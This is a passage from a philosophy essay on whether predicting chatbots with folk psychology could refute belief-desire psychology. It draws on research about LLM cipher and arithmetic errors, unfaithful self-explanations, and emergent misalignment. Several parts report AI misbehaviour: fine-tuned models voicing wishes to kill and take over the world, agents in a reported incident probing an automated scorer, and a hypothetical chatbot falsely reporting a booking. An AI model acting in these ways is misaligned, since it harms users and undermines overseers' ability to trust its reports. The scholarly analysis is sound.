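| Spelling a word from a list of other words | Using their first letters | 76% | Using their second letters | 3% |
| Applying a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
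| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Descending order | 80% | Ascending order | 82% |

The last row helps to check whether sorting backwards is difficult in itself. In a large sample of web text, "alphabetical order" appeared about 150 times as often as "reverse alphabetical order", whereas "descending order" appeared only about one and a half times as often as "ascending order". GPT-4 was much worse at sorting words in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order, but about equally good at sorting numbers in either order. If the difficulty came from sorting backwards, it should have had trouble with the numbers as well.

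Maria could have predicted some of these results from her own case. She might read "beer" for "bear" if she was in a hurry, and she would probably find reverse alphabetical order harder too. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. Maria could hardly have predicted this from her own case, because someone who counts letters one by one has no reason to do so much worse with 29.

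### Whether newer models still do this

The GPT-4 results are from 2023, and the researchers mostly asked it to answer straight away. Developers have since trained models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model of this kind. It did much better overall, but it decoded 92 per cent of the most probable group of sentences and only 47 per cent of the least probable. It also tended to use more tokens to work out improbable answers, which suggests that these were harder for it even when it got them right.

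The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. o1-preview was right 99.9 per cent of the time on second-letter acronyms and 100 per cent of the time on first-letter ones. The researchers suspected that the tasks had become too easy to show a difference, so they made some harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was again better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. With less probable sentences, it was also better at decoding a shift of 13 than the shift of 12 that Frank used.

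If a model makes no mistakes, researchers can't tell from its errors which tasks are harder for it. The theory can still be refuted, because McCoy and colleagues claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models can't do them. To test the claim on a newer model, researchers would need notes difficult enough for it to get some wrong, and would compare its mistakes on probable and improbable messages of the same length. If it made equally many mistakes on both kinds, the theory would be wrong about that model.

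Research on other models mostly fits the theory. *CipherBank* (2025) tested models including DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, and found that all of them made many mistakes with names in two of its more complicated ciphers. This is expected if models rely on what is probable, because the rest of a message usually gives little help in guessing a name. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites earlier findings that GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13 well but were less accurate with others. Its own method, which generates more detailed instructions for a task, helped most with the uncommon shifts. The paper suggests this was because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet. If so, Maria's correction should also depend on how she words her request.

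These models are old now too, and a current chatbot may decode Frank's note perfectly, especially if it can write and run a short program. McCoy and colleagues suggested, as a possible remedy, adding a component that runs programs. A program that shifts letters treats "bear" and "beer" alike, much as Maria would. If her chatbot uses one, her original prediction was right, and correcting it with a theory based on GPT-4 would make it worse. As with people, giving a theory more weight brings more of its error into her prediction.

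### Asking the model how it works

Maria might try to avoid all this by asking the chatbot how it decodes a note, but a language model's description of its method can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers such as 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

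Other models may add in yet another way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of spiral. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" method, which combines the spirals for the two numbers roughly as one can add hours by turning the hand of a clock.

If Maria had predicted Claude's answer by doing the sum herself, she would have been right. But Goldman's conditions for simulation require the simulator and the target to use the same process, so her success would have been partly luck, or at least due to any good method of adding giving the same answer. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model works as she does. Mistakes would be more informative, because a person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, which is too low, while a system that estimates the size of a sum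 separately from its last digit could plausibly get 105 as easily as 85.

Claude's description was false, but that doesn't mean the model was being deceptive. People can't state the rules of their own grammar either, and may give wrong ones if asked. The school method is also the explanation that would appear most often in the human writing a model is trained on. Maria therefore needs to check the chatbot's account of itself as she would any other theory about it.

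The same gap between description and performance occurs with ciphers. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had to decode the meaningless text "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. GPT-4o correctly explained that it needed to move each letter back three places, then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe". GPT-4o got the second word right but replaced "rakibo" with an English word that starts the same way. This is only one example, but it is the kind of mistake that McCoy and colleagues would predict, and nobody could have predicted it from GPT-4o's description of the method.

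### What the model seems to want

So far Maria has assumed that the chatbot will at least try to decode the note, as she would for a friend. Suppose she learns that the company has fine-tuned it, which means giving a trained model further training for a particular job, in this case programming. The training examples contained security flaws that the code's users weren't told about. Maria imagines that if she had learned to program from bad examples, she would write bad code, but she would still decode a friend's note honestly and have no new wish to hurt anyone.

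In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that this prediction fails for GPT-4o. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the model answered unrelated questions by expressing a willingness to kill people and a goal of taking over the world, though nothing of the kind was in the training examples. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein describe and reproduce the result in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). Marks and colleagues call it surprising because insecure code has no apparent connection to world domination. Hindsight bias makes known results seem more predictable, so the fact that researchers still call this one surprising suggests they did not expect it. Predictions recorded before the experiment would be better evidence.

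The size of the effect is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues chose their eight main questions after seeing the answers, because they found those answers interesting. About 20 per cent of answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein instead gave each model 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

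They compared each model trained on insecure code with the same model trained on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two of twelve openly available models became consistently misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping the training early often prevented it. If Maria corrected her predictions by assuming that any bad training makes a chatbot malicious, she would be wrong about most of these models.

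Other kinds of training can have a larger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that after narrow training in medicine, finance or sport, between 27 and 35 per cent of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings that the measured rate depends heavily on the format of the answers, which judge scores them and the judge's threshold for misalignment. It also notes that such scores may not distinguish a misaligned model from one that has generally got worse at answering.

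### When to ask what a person would do

The persona selection model, a theory from Marks and colleagues, would have helped Maria with this prediction. According to the theory, a language model first learns to write as a wide range of characters, because predicting human text requires it. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. When Marks and colleagues say that the model "simulates" these characters, they mean that it produces what the characters would say, not that it reuses a process it shares with them, which is what the word means in simulation theory.

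On this theory, Maria should have asked what sort of person would slip security flaws into someone else's program without telling them, instead of how she would change if she had learned from bad examples. Someone who would do that might well be malicious, so training on the insecure code makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in other ways too. This is close to Gordon's idea of imagining being the other person instead of imagining yourself in their place, except that Maria first has to work out who the person is.

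The theory also makes a different prediction from the simple view that bad examples do harm. If the user in each example explicitly asks for insecure code, supplying it is no sign of malice, so the training shouldn't make the Assistant malicious. Marks and colleagues report that it doesn't, even though the code is the same. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which a technique of this kind reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20 per cent to about 3 per cent.

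But changing the request doesn't completely remove the problem. In the same study, the right prompts could still bring out much of the unwanted behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also reports that, in one set of experiments on other unwanted behaviours, the technique made two of six models more willing to comply when someone explicitly asked for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. A person who had only ever done wrong when asked might also be more willing to do it when asked, so this doesn't clearly count against the theory. It does show that Maria couldn't rely on the technique alone.

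Marks and colleagues also describe work on GPT-4o that found a pattern of internal activity which increases after training on bad examples. Strengthening the pattern makes the model's answers more misaligned, and weakening it makes them less so. The same pattern is active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which supports the claim that training draws on characters the model has already learned.

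However, one can also predict misalignment without mentioning characters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before any narrow training, and from this could predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Their measurements may partly reflect characters, in which case the two theories are compatible. But Maria could use such a prediction without attributing any motive to the model, just as she could predict that a bridge will sway.

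### What would count against the persona selection model

The persona selection model predicts that a chatbot will have human-like aims, but not that it will have human-like abilities. It suggests that an ordinary Assistant will honestly try to decode Frank's note, as a helpful person would, but it doesn't predict whether the answer will be "bear" or "beer". Maria can therefore use her own case to predict what the chatbot will try to do, but she needs something like McCoy and colleagues' theory to predict how well it will do.

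The theory may also explain why Claude described the school method of addition. A human-like character would say that it carried the 1, however the model computed the sum. Marks and colleagues note that assistants sometimes talk as if they were human. Claude has referred to "our ancestors" in an answer about sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer.

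It is less clear what behaviour would show that the theory is false. Marks and colleagues accept that behaviour very unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against it. But chatbots do sometimes behave this way, for example when they state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues compare this with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to make a mistake, or may not know the boiling point. The line would be a bad guide to the character only if the author had some other purpose, such as sending a coded message. They think a chatbot's odd mistakes mostly resemble the first two cases, because the underlying model lacks the ability to play the character properly.

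This explanation is reasonable for counting letters, but it could excuse almost any failed prediction, just as a failed simulation can always be blamed on wrong inputs. The danger is clear in an example from Marks and colleagues, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It worked out that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then apologised and changed its answer. The model could do the sum, so Marks and colleagues suggest that it was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one knowledgeable and one inclined to say no to such questions. To keep the theory testable, they would have to measure a model's abilities separately and say beforehand which ideas of the Assistant it has learned.

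A more serious difficulty comes from an experiment in which the Assistant wasn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposed to toss a coin. Heads meant a probability puzzle, a kind of task the model tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful request. The message broke off just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before its Assistant training, the model gave each result about half the time over many variations. A good writer with no stake in the result would also have made them about equally likely. So something like the Assistant's preferences affected text that was meant to be the user's, and Maria couldn't have predicted this just by asking how the Assistant would behave. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their theory explains what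 chatbots do, and say that further training could make it less accurate.

Even when an AI system clearly pursues a goal, its motive may not be the obvious one. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examines the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. It concludes that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to their test. Someone who reasoned from how people cheat in exams would probably have guessed that the agents wanted the answers.

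The table lists these corrections, each with an observation that would count against it. Some corrections replace one desire with another, while others don't mention beliefs or desires.

| Correction | Source | Observation that would refute it | Does it mention beliefs or desires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model continues a text, so its reply depends on the dialogue format | Marks and colleagues | The model answers bare requests just as it answers those in a dialogue | No |
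| Mistakes with letters arise because the model receives tokens | *From Tokens To Agents* | The mistakes stay the same however the words are split | No |
| Improbable answers are harder than probable ones | McCoy and colleagues | A model that makes mistakes makes as many with probable answers as with improbable ones of the same length | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by a different method from the one it describes | Lindsey and colleagues | Blocking the paths that supposedly do the addition leaves its sums unchanged | No |
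| Training on insecure code leads to harmful answers on other subjects | Schreiber and Goldstein | Models trained on insecure code do no worse than those trained on secure code, as happened with several models | No, unless it explains the answers by a wish to do harm |
| Internal activity before narrow training predicts how aligned the answers will be afterwards | Zhang and colleagues | The predictions are no better than chance on new models or questions | No |
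| The Assistant becomes like the sort of person who would behave as it did in training | Marks and colleagues | Insecure code has the same broad effect whether or not the user in the examples asked for it | Yes |
| The agents in the Hugging Face incident mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Wijk and colleagues | Further records show that most of them were looking for the answers | Yes |

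## What a failed prediction refutes

Simulation seemed to protect beliefs and desires from Churchland's argument because it used no information that could be false. But corrections do use such information, and Maria needs more corrections for a chatbot than for Frank. One could therefore argue that folk psychology can be refuted when people apply it to AI systems, even if simulation protects it elsewhere.

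1. Eliminativists can show that beliefs and desires don't exist only if folk psychology is a theory that could turn out to be false.
2. On hybrid accounts, mindreaders use information that could be false to choose pretend inputs and to correct for differences between themselves and the target.
3. The more a target differs from the mindreader, the more a prediction depends on this information.
4. AI systems differ greatly from people.
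5. So when people use folk psychology to predict AI systems, they depend heavily on information that could be false.
6. So folk psychology could turn out to be false when people apply it to AI systems.

Shanahan (2024), in *Talking about Large Language Models*, supports the claim about difference. He describes chatbots as "fundamentally not like us" and warns that treating them as human can lead people to expect human-level performance on tasks where the systems can't match humans. The last step of the argument is doubtful, because people rely mostly on information about how a chatbot differs from them, whereas Churchland's target was a set of laws about beliefs and desires. A failed prediction shows that Maria was wrong about something, but her mistake may have been about how the chatbot differs from her rather than about beliefs and desires.

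### One failed booking

Suppose Maria asks a chatbot to book a table at Central Café for Friday, and to tell her if it can't. She assumes that it wants to help her and will find out whether the booking has worked. She therefore predicts that if she has no table, it will tell her. The chatbot replies that it has booked the table. On Friday, she and Frank arrive to find that the café has no record of them.

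| Possible fault | What may have happened | How Maria could check |
|---|---|---|
| The pretend inputs | The café's website showed a thank-you page without saving the booking, so the chatbot had good grounds for reporting success | Read the text that the chatbot received from the website |
| Quarantine | Maria knew that the café confirms every booking by phone, and expected the chatbot to wait for a call it knew nothing about | Mention the call in the request and see whether the chatbot waits |
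| The similarity assumption | The website reported an error. Maria would have noticed the conflict between the error and the words "I've booked your table", but nothing in the way the chatbot writes a reply does this | Show the chatbot both texts and ask whether they agree, then see whether it still makes the mistake when nobody asks |
| The correcting theory | Maria had read that companies train chatbots to admit failure, so she trusted the report more than she would have trusted a stranger's | Set up many bookings that are bound to fail, and count how often the chatbot admits it |
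| The claim that the chatbot has attitudes | It had no belief about the table and no desire to help, and wrote what usually follows such a request | See whether attributing beliefs and desires to it improves predictions across many tasks |

When Stich and Nichols discussed simulations of people, they considered only two causes of a failed prediction: wrong pretend inputs and a difference between the two decision-making systems. Nobody who mispredicts a friend seriously wonders whether the friend has any beliefs. If Frank had promised to book the table, Maria would have concluded that he forgot, or that he cared less about Friday than she did. When a prediction about a chatbot fails, a lack of beliefs is a serious possible explanation, to be considered alongside the others.

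A little probability theory shows how the competition works. Let *q*₁ to *q*₅ be the probabilities that Maria gives, before Friday, to each of the five claims in the table being false, with *q*₅ for the claim that the chatbot has attitudes. Suppose that the claims are independent, that the prediction is bound to succeed if they are all true, and that it is equally likely to fail whichever of them are false. After a failure, the probability that the chatbot has no attitudes is

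*q*₅ / [1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)(1 − *q*₃)(1 − *q*₄)(1 − *q*₅)].

If all five probabilities are 0.1, a failure raises the probability that the chatbot has no attitudes from 0.1 to 0.24. If Maria instead gives the similarity assumption and her correcting theory each a 0.5 chance of being false, the same failure raises it only to 0.12. This is a problem for the argument from corrections. When a prediction depends heavily on doubtful corrections, its failure is weaker evidence about beliefs and desires, because the corrections are more likely to be wrong.

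Maria can get stronger evidence by ruling out the other explanations. Suppose she confirms the inputs, the quarantine and the similarity assumption, and tests her correcting theory until she gives it only a 0.1 chance of being false. If she again starts with a 0.1 probability that the chatbot has no attitudes, a failed prediction would raise that probability to 0.53.

She can check far more about a chatbot than about Frank. Its developers could show her everything it received, run the same request a hundred times, and change one word to see what happens. Chalmers (2025) adds in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can have near-full knowledge of the algorithm an AI system is running, which they don't have for anyone's brain. AI systems may be good test cases for folk psychology because investigators can rule out other explanations for a failed prediction,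 not because the corrections are large.

One of the simplifying assumptions probably exaggerates how much a failure reveals. A system without attitudes may still behave just as someone with them would. Readers can often predict what Sherlock Holmes will do, although he doesn't exist and so believes nothing. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that folk psychology is an effective tool for predicting language models, but treats the Assistant as a fictional character that the model generates. If that is right, Maria's successful predictions are no more evidence that the chatbot has beliefs than readers' successful predictions are evidence that Holmes does.

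### Whose theory has failed

Suppose Maria's checks suggest that the error is in her correcting theory, and that companies' training affects honesty less than she had read. This is a mistake about machine learning, and researchers in that field would have to correct it. The same would be true if the theories about tokens and probable text in the previous section turned out to be wrong. Likewise, if Sam wrongly predicts that a short-sighted hiker will miss a bear at twenty feet because he misjudges how far short-sighted people can see, his mistake is about optics.

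A defender of the argument can reply that folk psychology has always drawn on knowledge of other subjects. People use what they know about alcohol to predict how a drunk friend will act, and what they know about sleep to predict how a tired child will. Stich and Ravenscroft admit that there is no obvious way to decide which abilities count as folk-psychological. Also, most people don't draw on machine learning when they correct for the differences between chatbots and people. Someone who loses confidence in a chatbot after it fails an easy question is using a rule of thumb about people, and Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments suggest that the rule misled them.

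The reply is right about rules of thumb like this one. If folk psychology includes everything people use to predict one another, some of it is false of chatbots. But on such a broad definition, if one part is false, that is little evidence against the rest.

Even a mistake that clearly belongs to folk psychology may not refute the existence of beliefs and desires. Similarly, in the first half of the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory of gravity. They suspected a missing planet rather than an error in the theory, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Mercury strayed too, and astronomers spent decades looking for another planet, which they called Vulcan. They never found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

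An eliminativist could say that corrections for chatbots are more like Vulcan than like Neptune. If every new model needs its own corrections, and none of them helps with the next model, the central idea that these systems act on beliefs and desires may be wrong. A little evidence supports this view. The four chatbots that He and colleagues tested differed so much in generosity that a correction that worked for one would have failed for another. But people also differ in generosity, and nobody concludes from this that they have no desires.

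Failed predictions about people have sometimes led to better theories that still attribute beliefs and desires to them. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, gives the example of satisficing, the habit of taking the first option that is good enough. Economists who assumed that everyone compares all the options would have mispredicted Frank, who walked past a cheaper bar. Satisficing explains his choice without denying that he wanted a beer and believed the café had some. Wilder suggests looking for similar ideas about language models.

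Wilder also observes that a model's traits go together much as a person's do, but that models switch between sets of traits in ways people don't. If so, what people know about character still helps, since a chatbot that sabotages code is likely to be malicious in other ways. Their mistake is to assume that the chatbot's character will stay the same. That assumption could cause many bad predictions without giving us reason to doubt that beliefs exist.

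A failed prediction would threaten beliefs and desires directly only if it concerned the principle that connects them with action. Chalmers grants that the psychology of AI systems may be quite unlike ours, but he expects any system with beliefs and desires to obey some version of this principle, because acting on what one believes and wants is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. On this view, Maria could never discover that a chatbot had beliefs and desires but systematically failed to act on them, only that it had none.

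Making the principle true by definition doesn't show that beliefs exist. "Unicorns have one horn" is true by definition, and there are no unicorns. Churchland could agree with Chalmers about what believing involves and still say that nothing has beliefs. But a chatbot can't show that nothing does. If a wooden duck doesn't fly away from a hunter, the hunter learns that it isn't a duck and has no reason to change their mind about ducks. Churchland's own version of the principle begins "for any person x", so a chatbot that breaks it is a counterexample only if the chatbot is a person.

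### People need correcting too

If needing corrections makes folk psychology refutable, it was refutable long before chatbots existed. Maria has to correct for Frank's haste, and Sam for Tom's eyesight. On this objection, AI systems need the same kind of correction as every human target, only more of it.

The best reply is that the less a target resembles the mindreader, the more the mindreader has to rely on the correcting theory, and the more harm a false theory does. Also, some differences aren't a matter of degree. Maria can simulate a hasty man by making herself stop at the first acceptable option. It is much less clear what she could change in herself to simulate a system that writes its report one token at a time.

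But language models differ from people more in some respects than in others. How well a simulation works depends on how much the target differs in ways that affect the particular prediction. A language model's mechanisms may be stranger to us than a bear's, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and most people would find its half of a conversation easier to predict than the bear's next move. With Frank's coded note, Maria needed little correction to predict what the chatbot would try to do, but much more to predict how well it would do it.

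What the corrections are about weakens the argument more than the question of degree does. Many of the largest corrections concern spelling, arithmetic and ciphers, not beliefs or desires. Emergent misalignment is an exception, because Maria may have to change her view of what the model wants. But where the chatbot is least like her, a false correcting theory usually shows that she misunderstood a mechanism, not that she was wrong to attribute a belief.

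### Whether platitudes could be false anyway

Eliminativists may not need any corrections. Stich and Ravenscroft distinguish an internal from an external sense of "folk psychology". In the internal sense, it is whatever stored information produces people's everyday abilities to describe, explain and predict one another. People exercise some of these abilities without words, as when a baseball umpire sees a furious manager coming and quickly backs away. In the external sense, folk psychology is the platitudes about the mind that people readily accept, or a theory that puts those platitudes in order. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory*, Ravenscroft calls these the mindreading approach and the platitude approach.

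Linguists face a similar choice about grammar. Some want to discover the rules in speakers' heads that produce their judgements about sentences. Others want only a neat set of rules that agrees with those judgements, whether or not speakers use those rules.

Stich and Ravenscroft therefore think eliminativists can accept simulation if they use the external sense. Even if nobody has a theory of minds in their head, a theory built from the platitudes could be badly wrong, and eliminativists could then make their case without appealing to hybrid accounts, corrections or chatbots.

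Someone who still thinks that corrections matter can reply that refuting folk psychology in the external sense would matter little. Stich and Ravenscroft themselves point out that many equally simple theories could imply the same platitudes, so there may be no single theory to refute. They add that such a theory may have nothing to do with how people predict one another, in which case refuting it might not cast doubt on their predictions. In the internal sense, folk psychology is what people use to make those predictions, so it would matter much more if it were false.

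But the internal sense carries a risk for eliminativists. If the stored information consists entirely of instructions, it can't be true or false. Stich and Ravenscroft think the same would hold if it were a neural network with no single best translation into sentences. They add in a note that instructions might still presuppose claims that could be false. For example, "remind him if he has forgotten" presupposes that people remember things.

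Hybrid accounts seem to remove this risk, because a correcting theory can by definition be true or false, but the claims they put in people's heads are mostly not the ones eliminativists want to target. If Maria thinks that chatbots admit their failures, she has a claim in her head that may be wrong. But she uses her own decision-making instead of a law about how beliefs and desires combine. The closest thing to an internal target for Churchland is the general information in Nichols and Stich's detection mechanisms.

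Chatbots don't make good counterexamples to the platitudes either. One of Stich and Ravenscroft's examples is that a person who believes all scorpions are poisonous, and comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically come to believe that the pet is poisonous. A chatbot might assert the first two claims and deny the third. But the platitude is about persons, and "typically" allows for exceptions even among them. The chatbot would be a counterexample only to a broader platitude, such as that anything able to hold a sensible conversation understands what it is talking about. Some people probably accept that, and chatbots may show that they are wrong about which things have beliefs, but whether anything has beliefs is a different question.

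### Refuted or merely unnecessary

Even if the argument from corrections worked perfectly, it would show only that folk psychology could be false, not that it is false. Every accepted theory in physics is refutable too.

Refutability still matters against simulation theorists such as Gordon and Goldman, who hoped to answer the eliminativist without examining folk psychology's record. If mindreading depends on claims that could be false, they have to examine it. The record with chatbots is mixed, since people usually know what chatbots will try to do but badly mispredict what they will choose. That falls well short of showing that the theory is seriously mistaken.

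A different danger is that beliefs and desires become unnecessary. Suppose the chatbot's developers measure its internal activity just after it receives an error from the café's website. They use these measurements to predict whether it will report a successful booking, and they are right 95 times out of 100. Maria predicts as well as she can from the beliefs and desires she attributes to the chatbot, and she is right 80 times. The developers never mention beliefs, and they could use the same method even if they thought talk of chatbots' beliefs was nonsense.

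They haven't refuted Maria. She may say that the chatbot falsely believed it had a table, and the activity they measured may be what that belief consists in. Egan argues similarly in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that even if neural network models of the human mind don't vindicate folk psychology, that doesn't make it false, just as there may still be tables and chairs even though quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ideas about ordinary objects.

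An eliminativist can answer that tables are a poor comparison, because people can see and touch them. Physicists gave up caloric, the fluid that was supposed to carry heat, because they could explain heat better without it, although they never observed that it was absent. Churchland held that Maria is justified in thinking that Frank wants a beer only because this hypothesis explains and predicts better than its rivals. If the same standard applies to the chatbot, and the developers' account is better in every way, then Maria has lost her reason for attributing beliefs to it, though nobody has shown that it has no beliefs.

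This seems right, and it threatens the case for attributing attitudes to AIs more than any single failed prediction does. It is less of a threat in Frank's case, because neuroscientists can't yet predict how he will spend his evenings, and Maria may have other grounds for attributing desires to him. For instance, if Goldman is right about introspection, Maria knows from her own case what wanting a beer is.

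The claim that the chatbot has attitudes survives for now because the developers' account isn't better in every way. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict better, but says people may find it very hard to understand, and that it can leave out why the system acted and miss generalisations. In the booking case, one pattern of activity might predict false reports about tables and another false reports about parcels. If Maria says that the chatbot wants its user to be pleased, she covers both cases and can predict what it will do about a lost library book.

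Researchers could test whether Maria is right by letting her and the developers study the bookings, then asking them to predict what the chatbot will say about parcels. If the developers predict no better when they add the beliefs and desires Maria attributes to the chatbot to their own measurements, her attributions are redundant for predicting these answers. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that thinking of a language model as graphics cards and network layers hardly helps anyone trying to prompt it. That is true of most users, but it shows only that attributing beliefs and desires is more convenient for them. A developer with good measurements might not need to do so.

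How much redundancy matters also depends on what folk psychology claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "heavy-duty" and "light-duty" versions. On a heavy-duty version, beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and developers could in principle examine a chatbot's workings and find nothing that fits this description. On a light-duty version such as Dennett's, attributing beliefs is a quick way to predict what a system will do. It implies nothing about the system's machinery, so no discovery about the machinery could refute it, but it would be pointless if the predictions never worked.

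### What each position stands to lose

Dung and Thormann (2026) call people "inflationists" if they think mental states play a key role in explaining what language models can do. Inflationists disagree about what having such states involves, so a failed prediction has different implications for their views.

For an interpretationist, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, apply this view to a puzzle about meaning. A library contains meaningful text without meaning anything by it, and much of what a language model writes could be meaningful in the same second-hand way. But models also seem to invent names and use them to refer to new things, which a library can't do. This is easy to explain if models have beliefs and intentions.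 Lederman and Mahowald don't insist that they do, and stress that under interpretationism even very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires, whether or not they are conscious.

On this view, having beliefs just means behaving in ways that beliefs explain well, so a chatbot that Maria mispredicts on every kind of task has no beliefs, whatever is going on inside it. Failed predictions on one Friday are far from enough to show that it has none, because beliefs only have to explain its behaviour well overall.

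Redundancy is a problem for interpretationists only if "well explained" means "explained better than in any other way", and they shouldn't accept that reading. A complete neuroscience might one day predict Frank's behavior better than Maria can, but that wouldn't mean he had no desire for a beer.

Interpretationists also have to decide which system they are interpreting. Simon Goldstein, in a comment on the blog pauldfr, argues that people should attribute beliefs and desires to individual agents, roughly one per conversation, rather than look for a single set that belongs to the whole model. On this view, if a chatbot admits a failed booking to Maria on Monday and hides one from her on Friday, she has dealt with two agents, each of which may be consistent.

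This fits Wilder's observation about switching, but it could also excuse too many failed predictions. Whenever a prediction carried over from an earlier conversation fails, Goldstein can say that Maria was talking to somebody else. To keep his view testable, he has to rely on predictions within a single conversation. If the chatbot reads an error message and reports a successful booking three lines later, he can't attribute the failed prediction to a second agent.

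In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations and stable dispositions to act, in addition to well-explained behaviour. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but they don't find the overall evidence decisive. A failed prediction like Maria's bears more on the dispositions than on the representations, because a chatbot that pursues a goal only when the request is worded a certain way may represent the café's opening hours very well without wanting anything.

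Chalmers proposes that researchers build a "thought logging" system, which would take the facts about an AI system's computations and list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. He borrows the idea from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. With a thought log, Maria could settle most of the questions about her booking. If the log showed that the chatbot was confident it had a table, that would suggest the thank-you page had misled it. If the log showed that the chatbot knew it had failed and had the goal of pleasing Maria, that would mean she was wrong about what it wanted.

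No existing method can produce such a log, but some can detect states that resemble beliefs. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. They could tell from its internal activity which squares held black or white pieces. When they altered the activity to match a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board. The activity therefore carried information about the board and the network used that information, which are the two criteria in most theories of mental content.

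Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly there to see the tower. But a model edited this way doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: it should usually be true where one would expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different subjects and guide what the system does. The edited state guides what the model does, but it fits poorly with the model's other beliefs.

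The methods are even weaker for goals, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to extend the techniques that detect beliefs. A model's goals sometimes appear in its written reasoning, but that reasoning can be an inaccurate record of what produced the answer. So for now, Maria couldn't tell from a log whether the chatbot wanted to please her. The log would also depend on a theory of what makes an internal state mean one thing and not another, and Chalmers admits that nobody has a complete one. If a prediction based on the log failed, an error in that theory could also be the cause.

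It is hard to say what would count as failure for Chalmers's programme. He agrees with the Churchlands that "belief" and "desire" are crude terms, and expects researchers may have to replace them with more precise categories. He also allows for generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so even a thermostat has a goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he writes of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether these are real beliefs and desires. This makes it very likely that language models have attitudes in some sense, but that claim is much weaker than the one eliminativists deny. If researchers end up with categories that have little in common with belief and desire, Churchland could fairly say that he had predicted it.

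Even if researchers agreed, after years of careful checking, that no language model has ever believed anything, eliminativists would gain very little. That finding would be no reason to doubt that Frank has beliefs, unless his brain works like a language model in the relevant way.

William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon made an argument of this kind in 1990. We ordinarily think of beliefs as separate things. Frank believes that the café has beer and that Maria is inside, and he may go in because of the first belief and not the second. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that some neural networks have no separate state corresponding to any one belief, because information about every fact is spread over the same connections. If human memory works this way, they concluded, people don't have beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, researchers could change one fact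 by editing a small part of a language model, though the change didn't reach everything it should have. This is some evidence that language models store facts more separately than those networks do.

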